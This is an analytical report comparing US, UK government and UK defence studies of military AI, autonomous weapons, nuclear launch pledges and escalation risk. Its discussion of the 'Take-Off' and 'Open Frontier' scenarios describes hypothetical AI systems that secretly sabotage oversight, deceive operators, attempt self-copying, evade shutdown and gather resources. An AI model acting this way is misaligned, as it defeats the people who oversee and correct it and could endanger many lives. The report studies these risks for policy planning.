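1. Armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if they design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorises their use.
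2. The Department of Defense's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons are safe and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that America's rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

The Commission's legal argument is that AI could recognise targets better than people do. It cites a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties. It trusts American procedures largely because a 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

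The Commission's evidence about rivals is thinner. Russia sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and neither Russia nor China has published an equivalent of the American directive. But the Commission concedes that any procedures they have are secret, so it is partly inferring bad practice from the lack of published rules.

The commissioners think that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps by itself. They want more frequent human checks in a city than in a predictable, thinly populated environment, such as underwater or in space.

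This is sensible for protecting civilians, but it could endanger crisis stability. An autonomous weapon that damaged a submerged missile submarine or an early-warning satellite in orbit might kill few people or none, yet convince a nuclear power that a first strike had begun.

### How these weapons could widen a war

One cause of unintended escalation that NSCAI gives is that a system may fail to work as intended, for example by firing on the wrong ship. RAND would call the result accidental escalation.

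AI systems may also interact on the battlefield in complex ways that nobody has tested. For example, one navy might program its drones to follow intruders closely, while another programs its ships to fire on anything that follows them closely. Both systems could work as designed and still start a fight. Neither navy could rule this out, because neither has the other's software.

Machines or people may misread a signal or an action, as the AI advisers did in the Council's story "Orbits", and so escalate a conflict by accident. Like the Council, the Commission expects faster, more automated fighting to leave less time to de-escalate.

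Competition adds to the danger. If success in battle depends on AI, governments will feel pressure to deploy systems before testing them. They may also prefer systems that react quickly, which leave people less time to intervene. The Commission makes this point while discussing America's rivals, but the same reasoning applies to the United States too.

The chapter does not describe a particular crisis, specify where the fighting would stop or estimate how likely any of this is. It also cites no case in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an escalation. It covers unintended wars, so it leaves out preventive war.

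### Five recommendations

| Recommendation | Danger | Examples of what the Commission proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China | A state lets AI launch its nuclear weapons | A statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's account of its nuclear policy |
| Discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China | Inadvertent escalation | Rules for encounters between autonomous systems, and automated "tripwires" |
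| Develop standards with allies for building, testing and using the weapons | Badly designed or misused weapons behave unpredictably | Standards that build on existing Pentagon rules |
| Find technical means to verify future arms control agreements | States cannot check whether others comply | Authenticated records of a weapon's actions, open to spot checks |
| Fund research on preventing the weapons from spreading | Uncontrolled proliferation | Features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon |

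The rules on encounters are modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which governed how American and Soviet warships operated near one another. A tripwire is a limit in the software that prevents it from escalating in specified situations without a person's approval.

Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reports that the tripwire idea came from arms control experts, who proposed it to the Commission's representatives in November 2020 at a meeting organised by the Arms Control Association. The experts also called for human control of nuclear decisions and for talks with Russia and China. Klare writes that the final report included all of these proposals in some form.

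Tripwires would give people some of the decision time that automation removes. But programmers would have to decide beforehand which actions count as escalation, without always knowing the other side's thresholds. Tripwires would therefore work best for obvious thresholds, such as nuclear use, and worst for mistakes like the one UN forces made in Korea.

### Why an unverifiable nuclear pledge might help

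The nuclear pledge would reserve only the authorisation of nuclear use for humans. The Commission wants AI to help detect missile launches and eliminate false alarms. American policy already required an explicit order from the president, but the commissioners were less sure about other countries. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make such a pledge.

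No state could verify that another was keeping its promise. NSCAI argues that the promise could still be stabilising because it responds to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". States confident that their rivals are not building automated launch systems would have less incentive to build their own.

The Commission's reasoning fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by automating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Reassurance would then be useless, since a state would gain by automating even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

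An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a state values the outcomes at 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it alone automates, 1 if both automate, and 0 if it alone holds back. Let *p* be the probability the state assigns to its rival holding back.

- Holding back is worth 3*p* on average.
- Automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. A pledge that raised the state's confidence from 40% to 60% would therefore change its decision, even without verification. But if automating alone were worth 4 instead of 2, automating would be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from holding back, so the state would automate however confident it was.

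The argument therefore depends on whether a state gains by automating nuclear launch decisions when its rivals do not. Most nuclear powers would probably gain little. A country whose submarines can survive an attack does not need a machine to retaliate, and a machine that launches by mistake also endangers its owner.

The Commission admits one exception in a footnote. Some leaders may trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and a political agreement is unlikely to change their minds. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) raises another possible motive for automation, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order retaliation, but have less doubt about a machine programmed to retaliate. A government that wanted this advantage would have a reason to automate even if it fully trusted its rival.

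The Commission also does not explain why a promise alone would raise anyone's confidence. In the example, a state that secretly plans to automate still prefers its rival to hold back, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 1. It would sign the pledge too, so a signature is weak evidence that a state will hold back. A promise is more convincing when the state also does something costly or visible, such as changing its training and equipment.

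The better argument for the pledge is that the United States already intended to keep humans in charge, so it would lose little even if Russia or China cheated, and might gain if either believed the American promise.

### The case against a ban

That difference also explains why the Commission accepts an unverifiable pledge but rejects an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. Under a ban, the United States would give up weapons it expects to need and would be worse off if others cheated.

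The Commission has three main objections to a ban on autonomous weapons. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verification would require foreign inspectors to examine a weapon's code at short notice, which few armed forces would allow. And commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law.

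The verification problem is real, and nobody had solved it by 2021. The prediction that rivals would cheat is less well supported. Russia's faulty robots and China's exports of armed drones show a tolerance for risk, but neither country was breaking a treaty on autonomous weapons, because none existed. The objections apply most strongly to a ban on all autonomous weapons, and the Commission leaves room for later limits on specific types if states can verify compliance.

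### Can a state race and reduce the risk?

Critics thought the Commission's main advice would increase the danger described in its fourth chapter. Klare, writing about the January draft, saw a "distinct Cold War character" in its treatment of AI as the factor that would decide future wars. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* argues that the final report would fuel a new arms race "with little end in sight". It compares the warnings about China to Cold War claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles, and urges Congress to ask whether AI will decide future battles.

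Before the Commission finished its work, three groups concerned with AI risk (GCRI, FLI and CHAI) made a more moderate argument in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They accept that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its lead, but warn that pursuing advantage can lead to reckless innovation and that automated systems could set off "flash wars", unintended conflicts that begin very quickly. They cite a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

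The groups also pointed out that AI capabilities are harder to assess than conventional forces. Satellites can count tanks and ships but can't show how good an army's software is, so a rival may prepare for the worst. They wanted the Pentagon to reward safety above speed, and governments to set up more emergency lines between senior officials.

In the January draft, the commissioners answer with a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry". They believe the United States can adopt AI quickly and still test it carefully, while moving slowly would leave American forces exposed to less careful rivals.

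Testing makes malfunctions less likely, better defences may deter a deliberate attack, and better sensors could prevent a false alarm. The nuclear pledge is also compatible with the race, since the Commission sees no military advantage in letting a machine authorise a nuclear launch.

Even American weapons that worked perfectly could interact badly with Chinese ones, or lead a Chinese commander to misread an American move. Faster American forces would also give that commander less time to think. If the Commission is right that competition pushes states to deploy untested weapons, and that Russia and China test less carefully, then an American rush to get ahead could lead those two countries to deploy more unsafe weapons.

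The Commission could reply that China will race whatever Washington does. According to the draft, Beijing had been following a plan since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. That weakens the critics' case, though it doesn't show that American policy has no effect on how fast China deploys weapons or how well it tests them. Winning the race and avoiding accidental war are compatible goals on testing and nuclear authorisation, but they conflict over speed. The Commission also sets firmer deadlines for the race than for reducing risk. It wants military readiness by 2025, while the only milestone among its five risk-reduction measures is the next Nuclear Posture Review.

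### The pledge and the dialogue up to late 2026

The next Nuclear Posture Review, published in 2022, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. China followed sooner than the Commission's doubts would have suggested. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports. This does not prove that China would keep a more demanding promise, because Beijing may have given up as little as Washington did by endorsing the principle.

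The Commission had wanted to pursue the Russian half of the plan through an existing US-Russian dialogue on strategic security, but Washington suspended that dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, also expired in February 2026 without a successor. The paper suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons.

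During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, more than five years after the dialogue was proposed, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". The incident channel resembles the emergency lines that the three AI-risk groups requested in 2020.

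The Commission had wanted military, diplomatic and security officials to discuss crisis stability. The new dialogue has a broader agenda, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its launch in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Later that month, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a wider understanding in Shenzhen. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This extends beyond nuclear weapons to conventional fighting.

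*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that by the end of November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a "major" action and what a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a group of targets and lets the weapon do the rest is involved, and the Commission would allow that. The leaders in "Orbits" are also involved, since they make every decision themselves, even though AI systems have misinformed them beforehand.

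## The UK Government Office for Science: AI futures from slow progress to an arms race

Officials at the Government Office for Science wrote ten scenarios, five in 2023 and five in 2026, whereas the National Security Commission on AI planned for one expected future. British departments could use the scenarios to test their policies against a range of outcomes, from AI that falls short of expectations to AI that escapes control. The scenarios are mostly about jobs, public services and the safety of AI systems. Relations between states usually get a single paragraph, and the great powers don't go to war with each other by 2030 in any of the ten. But the danger of such a war is much more prominent in the 2026 edition, most of all in a scenario called "Take-Off".

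### Scenarios for a summit

The Office wrote the first set of scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and it acknowledges that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives because it worked quickly. Short versions appeared that October in the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full report, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. Each scenario lists "key turning points in 2025", a year that had already begun when the report came out.

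The October paper treats conflict mainly as one of the conditions in which AI develops. The Government Office for Science lists the level of global conflict, economic growth and limits on trade in AI hardware among the factors that will affect whether countries can agree on how to manage the risks. The paper only briefly considers whether AI might cause conflict. It suggests that lost jobs or automated financial markets could lead to geopolitical instability, but doesn't explain how.

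The Office also considers a more serious possibility, that AI could threaten human survival. To do so, an AI system would have to gain some control over something powerful, such as weapons or the financial system, and defeat the measures meant to stop it. It might then cause harm indirectly, by setting off a conflict. Many of the experts consulted thought a threat to human survival highly unlikely, but the Office found too little evidence to rule it out. The paper also sorts future risks into eight categories, which include loss of human control and unexpected interactions between AI systems but not war between states.

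### From 32 worlds to five

The Government Office for Science built the scenarios with help from more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It grouped 27 uncertain factors into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. The level of conflict in the world was one of four factors in the geopolitical context.

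For each uncertainty, the officials described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The geopolitical axis runs from a good outcome, in which countries share resources and align their regulations, to a bad one, in which they withhold resources, regulate in different directions, and face more conflict and supply chain disruption. Two outcomes on each of five axes give the 32 possible worlds. The Office calls this two-way split unrealistic, but using it kept the number of worlds small enough to examine.

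The officials next checked which outcomes could plausibly occur together. Each of the ten outcomes has to be compared with the eight on the other axes, which makes 10 × 8 ÷ 2 = 40 pairs. If the officials decided, for example, that very unsafe AI and close global cooperation cannot coexist, they would have to discard every world that contains both. Those worlds differ only on the other three axes, so this one decision would remove 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32. A few such decisions are enough to explain how the list shrank to the 13 on which the experts voted.

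The experts thought that low cooperation went best with unsafe AI and with highly capable AI, because building powerful systems might start an arms race. The Office calls this link "plausible", which seems fair. Rivalry tends to get worse in the finished scenarios as AI becomes more capable, but this is not a discovery, since the experts already believed it when they were sorting the worlds.

### The first set: rivalry without a war

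The Office scored the five scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means many people and companies can obtain the best systems.

| 2023 scenario | Global cooperation | Capability | Safety | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
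| AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, and only the one with slow AI progress reaches 3. A department could therefore test a policy against all five scenarios without learning how it would work if governments cooperated well.

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" is the scenario that comes closest to war. In 2025 a conflict interrupts the supply of advanced chips from a key manufacturer, and only the biggest companies can afford what is left, so independent developers turn to designs that need less computing power. Late in the decade they succeed, and release autonomous AI agents that anyone can download and adapt. The resulting cyber and military capabilities lead to a series of incidents and "emerging conflicts between blocks of countries".

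The Government Office for Science does not say which countries are in these blocs or what happens in the incidents. In the shorter October version, only cyber capabilities cause the trouble, so the officials added military capabilities when they expanded the story. They also concluded that if the best AI is free to download, controls on its original developers will not keep it out of anyone's armed forces, and governments will need some other way to prevent its military use or limit the resulting escalation.

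In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the systems are technically safe, but relations between states are just as bad, and countries race to develop AI before their adversaries do. Western governments also make some progress in bringing chip production home, which makes the blocs less dependent on one another and, according to the Office, raises the risk of conflict. This is the old argument that countries are less likely to fight when they have trade to lose. The report's evidence chapter, however, presents more chip-making in the United States as a way to make supplies safer for America and its allies. Both claims could be true, because a country that can survive the loss of Asian chip factories has less reason to avoid a war that would destroy them. The Office does not point out this trade-off, although the United States had already committed more than $50 billion to its chip industry.

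The other three scenarios contain no fighting. In the "Wild West", authoritarian states sell advanced AI systems abroad, foreign customers suspect the systems are spying on them, and other nations steal trade secrets on a large scale. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company builds what appears to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most cognitive tasks. Governments and companies have had some success cooperating on safety, but they cannot agree on how to handle the new system. The October version ends with a "dash for AI" as countries and companies compete for position, while the full narrative ends with slow progress on cooperation. In "AI Disappoints", worsening climate change and some early harms from AI make governments more willing to work together.

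The Office was also fairly calm in its background assessment of war. It observed in 2023 that most conflict was within states and that deaths in war had fallen since 1945. It also thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought Western countries and their allies closer together.

### A scale on which military competition never ends

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the earlier uncertainties but separated job losses from the use of AI, making six in total. Six uncertainties would give 64 combinations, but the Office does not describe a second round of elimination and voting. It rewrote four of the five existing stories, merged the fifth into one of them, and added a new one.

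It also redefined the ends of the geopolitical axis, now called "global cooperation". A score of 1 means rivalry over the most powerful and most militarised AI "drives international fragmentation and conflict" and disrupts the supply chains. A score of 5 means nations agree on shared standards for governing AI and the supply chains are fairly stable, but strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue.

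Unlike the good end of the 2023 axis, the 2026 definition does not include less conflict in the world. The Office describes its scores as covering the range of plausible outcomes for 2030. By setting the top of the scale where it did, it in effect treated an end to military competition over AI within four years as implausible, which is probably a safe forecast.

The Office also changed its definition of the bad end. In 2023 it defined this as poor cooperation and a high level of conflict, without saying that either caused the other. In 2026 it defined it as conflict caused by rivalry over AI. The Office similarly wrote in 2023 that highly capable AI could plausibly start an arms race, and in 2026 that greater capabilities increasingly drive such a race, "as we see today".

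Both versions of the axis combine things that can vary separately. Governments might agree on safety standards while fighting over territory, or stay at peace without agreeing on anything. A low score therefore does not always mean a high risk of war, as two of the 2026 scenarios show.

### The same AI, different politics

Four of the five new scenarios form two pairs with matching scores for AI capability. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1. The Office describes their AI systems in nearly identical words, saying that they write almost all computer code but produce few original insights. The assumption about original insights looked doubtful within months of publication. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both score 3 and have AI that can do most of what a remote office worker does. Within each pair, states treat one another very differently, so something other than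 AI capability must explain the difference.

"Slow Burn" scores 3 for cooperation. The American lead over China may be narrowing, and governments increasingly use trade controls to keep rivals from getting what they need to build AI. AI is central to military operations, including drone warfare, though people stay in the loop for most uses. States often attack one another's computer networks, but defensive AI limits the damage enough that the attacks do not seriously worsen relations.

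In "Open Frontier", which scores 2, attackers generally have the advantage. AI can run a weeks-long cyber campaign on its own, and hostile states and criminals use it to disrupt critical infrastructure. The Government Office for Science writes that cyberwarfare between states "is driving escalation", and that AI-generated content has caused several international incidents. Most of the world has split into an American and a Chinese sphere of influence. If the Office is right about these two scenarios, finding and fixing software flaws would do more to keep a rivalry under control than slowing AI down.

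How widely the technology spreads explains part of the difference between the scenarios. In "Open Frontier", anyone can download systems nearly as good as the best ones companies keep to themselves, and can easily remove the safeguards. Occasionally an operator loses control of a system, which then copies itself, gathers resources and avoids being shut down. The Office does not consider the possibility that such a system could attack a power grid and lead the victim to blame a foreign government, although this would fit the scenario well.

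Conflict also affects AI in "Open Frontier". After 2028, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves AI developers short of computing power, which slows progress. The Office places the conflict in East Asia. A separate annex explains that this would matter so much because Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, holds more than 70% of the global market. Much as in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the shortage pushes businesses towards cheaper, freely available systems, more people gain access to powerful AI, and cyberattacks multiply. In that earlier scenario, however, the shortage leads to a breakthrough.

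This is the most specific conflict between states in either edition, and the Office describes it in parts of two sentences. The Office does not say who is fighting, what they are fighting about, or whether "conflict" means a war, a blockade or something less. Nothing in the story indicates that AI caused it. To prepare for "Open Frontier", a government would need a plan for losing its chip supply at least as much as a policy on military AI.

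Soldiers in this scenario remain in the loop, even though selecting a target often takes seconds instead of hours. The Office's glossary defines being in the loop as keeping "meaningful oversight or decision making authority". An officer with a few seconds to approve a target has that authority, but it is hard to see how the oversight could be meaningful.

"Augmented Growth" is the only scenario in either edition to score 5 for cooperation. Harmful accidents and deliberate misuse have alarmed governments into working together, much as a nuclear explosion does in the National Intelligence Council's "Orbits". The European Union, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and other allies have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. International "red lines" also require a person in the loop for most military uses. Countries still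 fear losing their strategic advantage, and they increasingly suspect some governments of evading the rules. Compliance is only partial and is hard to verify, the same problem that led the American commissioners to reject a ban on autonomous weapons.

"Transformation Economy" scores 1, the lowest possible. The Government Office for Science describes no conflict or crisis between armed rivals in this scenario, although the definition of the scale would lead one to expect conflict. The serious problems for the British government come from dependence. Two American companies dominate AI, and other countries rely on foreign systems for their productivity and defence. In some cases they keep access to the best systems only if they stay politically aligned with the supplier. Britain has little bargaining power.

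In this scenario, countries adopt AI at different speeds, which produces "large and sudden shifts in relative economic power", and the faster adopters also pull ahead militarily. The Office does not discuss this as a possible cause of war, but a state that sees a rival gaining on it this quickly has the classic motive for preventive war.

### "Take-Off"

In the last scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and each generation speeds up the development of the next. From 2029 the best systems outperform human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems. The government uses them first, gives the other Five Eyes countries limited access several months later, and releases them to the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind.

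The Government Office for Science describes the resulting arms race as "as tense as the Cold War". States behave more recklessly because they fear a permanent disadvantage. The leader has millions of AI workers helping it to extend its lead, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. A more immediate danger is that even a small lead in capability could allow one side to use cyberattacks to leave the other "blind and defenceless". Adversaries are also developing swarms of drones that can fight together without human intervention, which threatens to upset the military balance.

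All three forms of escalation could follow. Leaders who fear permanent inferiority may escalate deliberately. Automated decisions may come so fast that one side misjudges the other's intentions, which is the usual cause of inadvertent escalation. An AI system may also cause accidental escalation by doing something its operators did not intend. Doubt about who carried out an attack makes each of these worse. A government that loses its satellites may have to decide within minutes whether a rival, a criminal group or a malfunction is responsible.

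The Office describes these dangers in general terms, without a crisis in which any of them comes true. It includes no collision between ships or failure of a warning system, and it names no place where fighting might start. "Orbits" has less detail about technology, but it sets out a sequence of decisions, so a planner can ask what would have interrupted it. A planner using "Take-Off" would first have to invent a sequence.

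The leading AI system is also misaligned. During training it acquired a goal of resisting human control without anyone noticing. It now controls critical systems (the Office does not specify which) and secretly sabotages work that might limit its independence. A leaked memo suggests that it once tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its operators dismiss such warnings, partly because it deceives them skilfully and partly because they are in a race. People still formally approve the most important decisions, but they usually accept recommendations they do not fully understand.

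The Government Office for Science writes that the American partnership is "now directing millions of the most intelligent AI 'remote workers'" and then mentions the most important military procurement decisions. The wording leaves it unclear whether the partnership or the AI workers make these decisions. If the workers do, a system with the goal of escaping human control could be choosing which weapons the United States buys.

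In "Take-Off", the arms race leads people to trust a dangerous system, as it does in *AI 2027*, a nongovernmental scenario published in 2025. But the Office's misaligned AI does not start a conflict or exploit the tension between the United States and China, even though that tension could help protect it, since a frightened government would be unlikely to switch off its best system. The October 2023 paper at least mentioned that an AI system's actions might cause a conflict. In the situation "Take-Off" describes, a false warning or distorted advice from the system would be enough to cause one, and the victim of any attack that followed would have no reason to doubt that the other government had ordered it.

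Nobody attacks, which is also puzzling. If a small lead can leave a rival defenceless, the United States already has the means to disarm China, and China has a strong reason to act before the United States does. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since the best systems appear only in 2029 and the story stops in 2030. A lead in AI may also be less useful than it sounds, because an attacker needs access to the right networks and cannot be sure beforehand that the attack will work everywhere. Nuclear weapons are perhaps the most obvious reason for restraint, but the narrative never mentions them, so it is unclear whether a "defenceless" country has also lost its ability to retaliate. If it has, "Take-Off" describes a collapse of crisis stability. Otherwise, the leader would be taking an enormous risk by attacking, and the arms race is less dangerous than the language suggests.

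The speed of AI progress also affects which side would want to strike early. The Office thinks the United States currently has a decisive lead in computing power, but that China's capacity to produce energy will probably help it over a longer period. In the outlook to 2040 for "Slow Burn", it warns that slower progress could allow China to overtake. Delay would then benefit China and give the United States more reason to strike early. China has more reason to do so in "Take-Off", where the American lead is self-reinforcing.

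The Office comes close to making this point in its outlook to 2040 for "Take-Off". It says that competition over critical supply chains could escalate into a wider conflict, and that disruption in strategically important regions could slow progress and narrow the leaders' advantage. It presents the narrower lead as a consequence of the disruption, but a government that was losing the race might see it as a reason to cause the disruption. The misaligned system might also take extreme measures after 2030 to keep or increase its power, such as launching cyberattacks, disrupting infrastructure or persuading powerful people, and in the most extreme case it could threaten human survival.

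The Office does not assign a probability to any of this. For the nearest scenario in the first edition, it reported only that some experts thought such outcomes implausible by 2030 and others thought them plausible enough to plan for.

### What changed between the editions

An annex to the 2026 edition matches each new scenario with the most similar old one. The table below shows the 2023 score before each arrow and the 2026 score after it.

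| 2026 scenario | Most similar 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety, later "security" | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 5 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 4 → 1 | 2 → 1 |

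The 2026 figures are the ones the Government Office for Science prints beside its narratives. Some of its charts differ slightly. For example, the chart for "Augmented Growth" shows about 4 for cooperation.

The arrows can mislead because the scores are relative to what seemed plausible when the officials wrote. "Open Frontier" falls from 3 to 1 for capability to show that progress has slowed, but a score of 1 in 2026 still means AI much more capable than that year's systems. The "Wild West" and "Open Frontier" both score 2 for cooperation, which obscures the change from fraud and espionage in the first to cyberwarfare between states and a conflict in East Asia in the second.

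The largest change is to the scenarios with the most capable AI. The Office had two of these in 2023. The first had powerful, unsafe systems that anyone could download, and the second had a single powerful system that had passed every agreed safety check and was controlled by a private company. "Take-Off" combines the unsafe AI of the first with the concentrated control of the second. It also moves that control from a company towards the state, in both the United States and China. The officials lowered the cooperation score to 1 because the race had become a main theme, whereas governments in the 2023 scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" had at least been trying to work together.

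Events since 2023 help explain the darker tone. The Government Office for Science points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a cheap and capable system in January 2025, and to a turn in American policy from safety towards growth. It also states that global tensions are at their highest since the aftermath of the Second World War. Taken literally, this would make 2026 tenser than the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and an arms race "as tense as the Cold War" would be slightly less tense than the present. The Office supports the claim with the Global Peace Index, which has worsened almost every year since 2014, but that trend does not show how the present compares with 1962.

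The Office's main scenarios now include some developments it once considered unlikely. The first edition included "wildcards", which it described as possible but not likely by 2030. In one, "Global dissonance", countries introduce export controls, build separate chip industries and neglect safety to develop AI faster. Trade controls are now part of even the mild "Slow Burn" scenario, and the neglect of safety is central to "Take-Off". In a new list of shocks for testing plans, the Office gives universal support for safety standards as its example of something nobody expects.

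Officials who use the scenarios can easily overlook conflict. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of them, including "Take-Off", to test its own plans. It reinterpreted "global cooperation" as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. This is sensible for a health department, but it leaves out the arms race.

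## Military planners: war as the setting for future forces

None of the ten AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science goes as far as a war between great powers. Military planners, by contrast, assume that such a war may come and ask what their forces would need to fight it. Air Vice-Marshal Mark Ridgway, who is in charge of futures and force design at the Ministry of Defence, introduces *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) as a study of the conditions in which British forces "might have to operate and fight". The study mostly does not address why they would be fighting.

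A military planner choosing between one large warship and several hundred drones wants to know whether the enemy will find the ship, how much warning its crew will have of a missile, and whether the drones will still work when the enemy jams their signals. The cause of the war makes little difference to those answers, but it matters to an official testing an AI policy, who wants to know what might prevent a crisis.

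### Eight places to fight

The ministry's futures staff identify conditions that recur across the five worlds of *Global Strategic Trends*, without describing a sequence of events. They sort these conditions into eight "spaces", two of which, the cognitive and the legal, are not physical.

| Space | What the ministry expects by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Maritime | Sensors make it harder to move unseen. Hypersonic missiles, and torpedoes that travel very fast inside a bubble of gas, threaten ships from further away. |
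| Land | Armies fight in crowded, digitally connected cities, where hiding is difficult. |
| Air | Opponents deliberately crowd the airspace before and during a war. Drone swarms threaten military and civilian sites. |
| Space | Civil and military satellites become hard to tell apart, and some states may put weapons in orbit. |
| Cyber and electromagnetic | Opponents jam signals and corrupt one another's data. |
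| Subterranean | Forces use hardened underground sites to keep operating under attack. |
| Cognitive | Deepfakes and disinformation leave leaders and the public unsure what is true. |
| Law | States exploit gaps in international law, and autonomous weapons make it harder to say who is responsible for an attack. |

### Speed, scale and control

The Ministry of Defence expects AI to be used in every space, mainly as a tool, so it doesn't give AI a space of its own. AI would combine data from many sensors, help commanders choose between options and guide uncrewed weapons. The ministry expects this to cut the time for a decision from minutes to seconds, as the American commissioners on AI had predicted five years earlier. An attacker who can't hide an army from sensors might instead achieve surprise by deceiving the sensors, or by exploiting the way an opponent's automated systems respond.

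The ministry also imagines AI letting small, digitally linked units spread out over large areas. If the links failed, a unit would operate partly or fully on its own with the help of "AI-enabled mission command". In ordinary mission command, a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. In the AI-enabled version, software would help with those decisions, or perhaps make them. Uncrewed systems, now used mostly for surveillance and single strikes, could become the main way to win a local fight.

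The ministry describes a series of steps away from having a human in the loop. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a person "starting the loop" only sets the process going. In some circumstances there might be no person in the loop at all. The ministry makes these steps conditional on AI that "verifiably outperforms humans". Engineers can verify that a system recognises tanks better than soldiers do by testing it on thousands of tanks. They have no comparable way to verify that it reads a nuclear-armed government's intentions better than a diplomat does, because crises involving such governments are rare and nobody can rerun them to find out what the other side would have done. By the ministry's own test, people should stay in the loop longest for decisions about escalation.

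The ministry is less clear about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It calls this "feasible by 2040" in the main text, but in its closing list of bets it classes the arrival and uneven adoption of superintelligence as high-impact, low-probability events. It advises force designers either to make contingency plans for such events or to accept the risk knowingly. It doesn't discuss what a state might do if it learned that a rival was about to have superintelligence.

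It also doesn't consider misaligned AI. The dangers it lists come from enemies who poison data, or manipulate or sabotage a system, so that the system makes bad decisions or reports threats that don't exist. The ministry also worries that the resulting distrust could lead to inadvertent escalation. Governments that doubt their systems, or can't tell whether a person or a machine is behind an opponent's move, may communicate badly and react too early.

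### How a war might start or spread

The Ministry of Defence never describes how a war begins, and AI is not the reason for any of the conflicts it mentions. It lists unresolved disputes that could escalate quickly and draw in larger powers, including Kashmir, Korea, and the territorial quarrels between Greece and Turkey. It thinks China is unlikely to change its position on Taiwan. It gives only one sentence to what would be the most important event in the document, a long and violent war involving NATO, in Europe or the Indo-Pacific, that could form the background to everything else.

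The ministry also describes how a confrontation could get worse. By 2040, it says, swarms of autonomous supply vehicles, commercial satellites and civilian AI agents may produce effects that look exactly like preparations for an attack. For example, a logistics system might respond to a closed port by sending hundreds of vehicles along a border road. The neighbouring state's software would report a build-up, although nobody had meant to signal anything. In "Orbits", by contrast, the AI advisers misread a real military signal.

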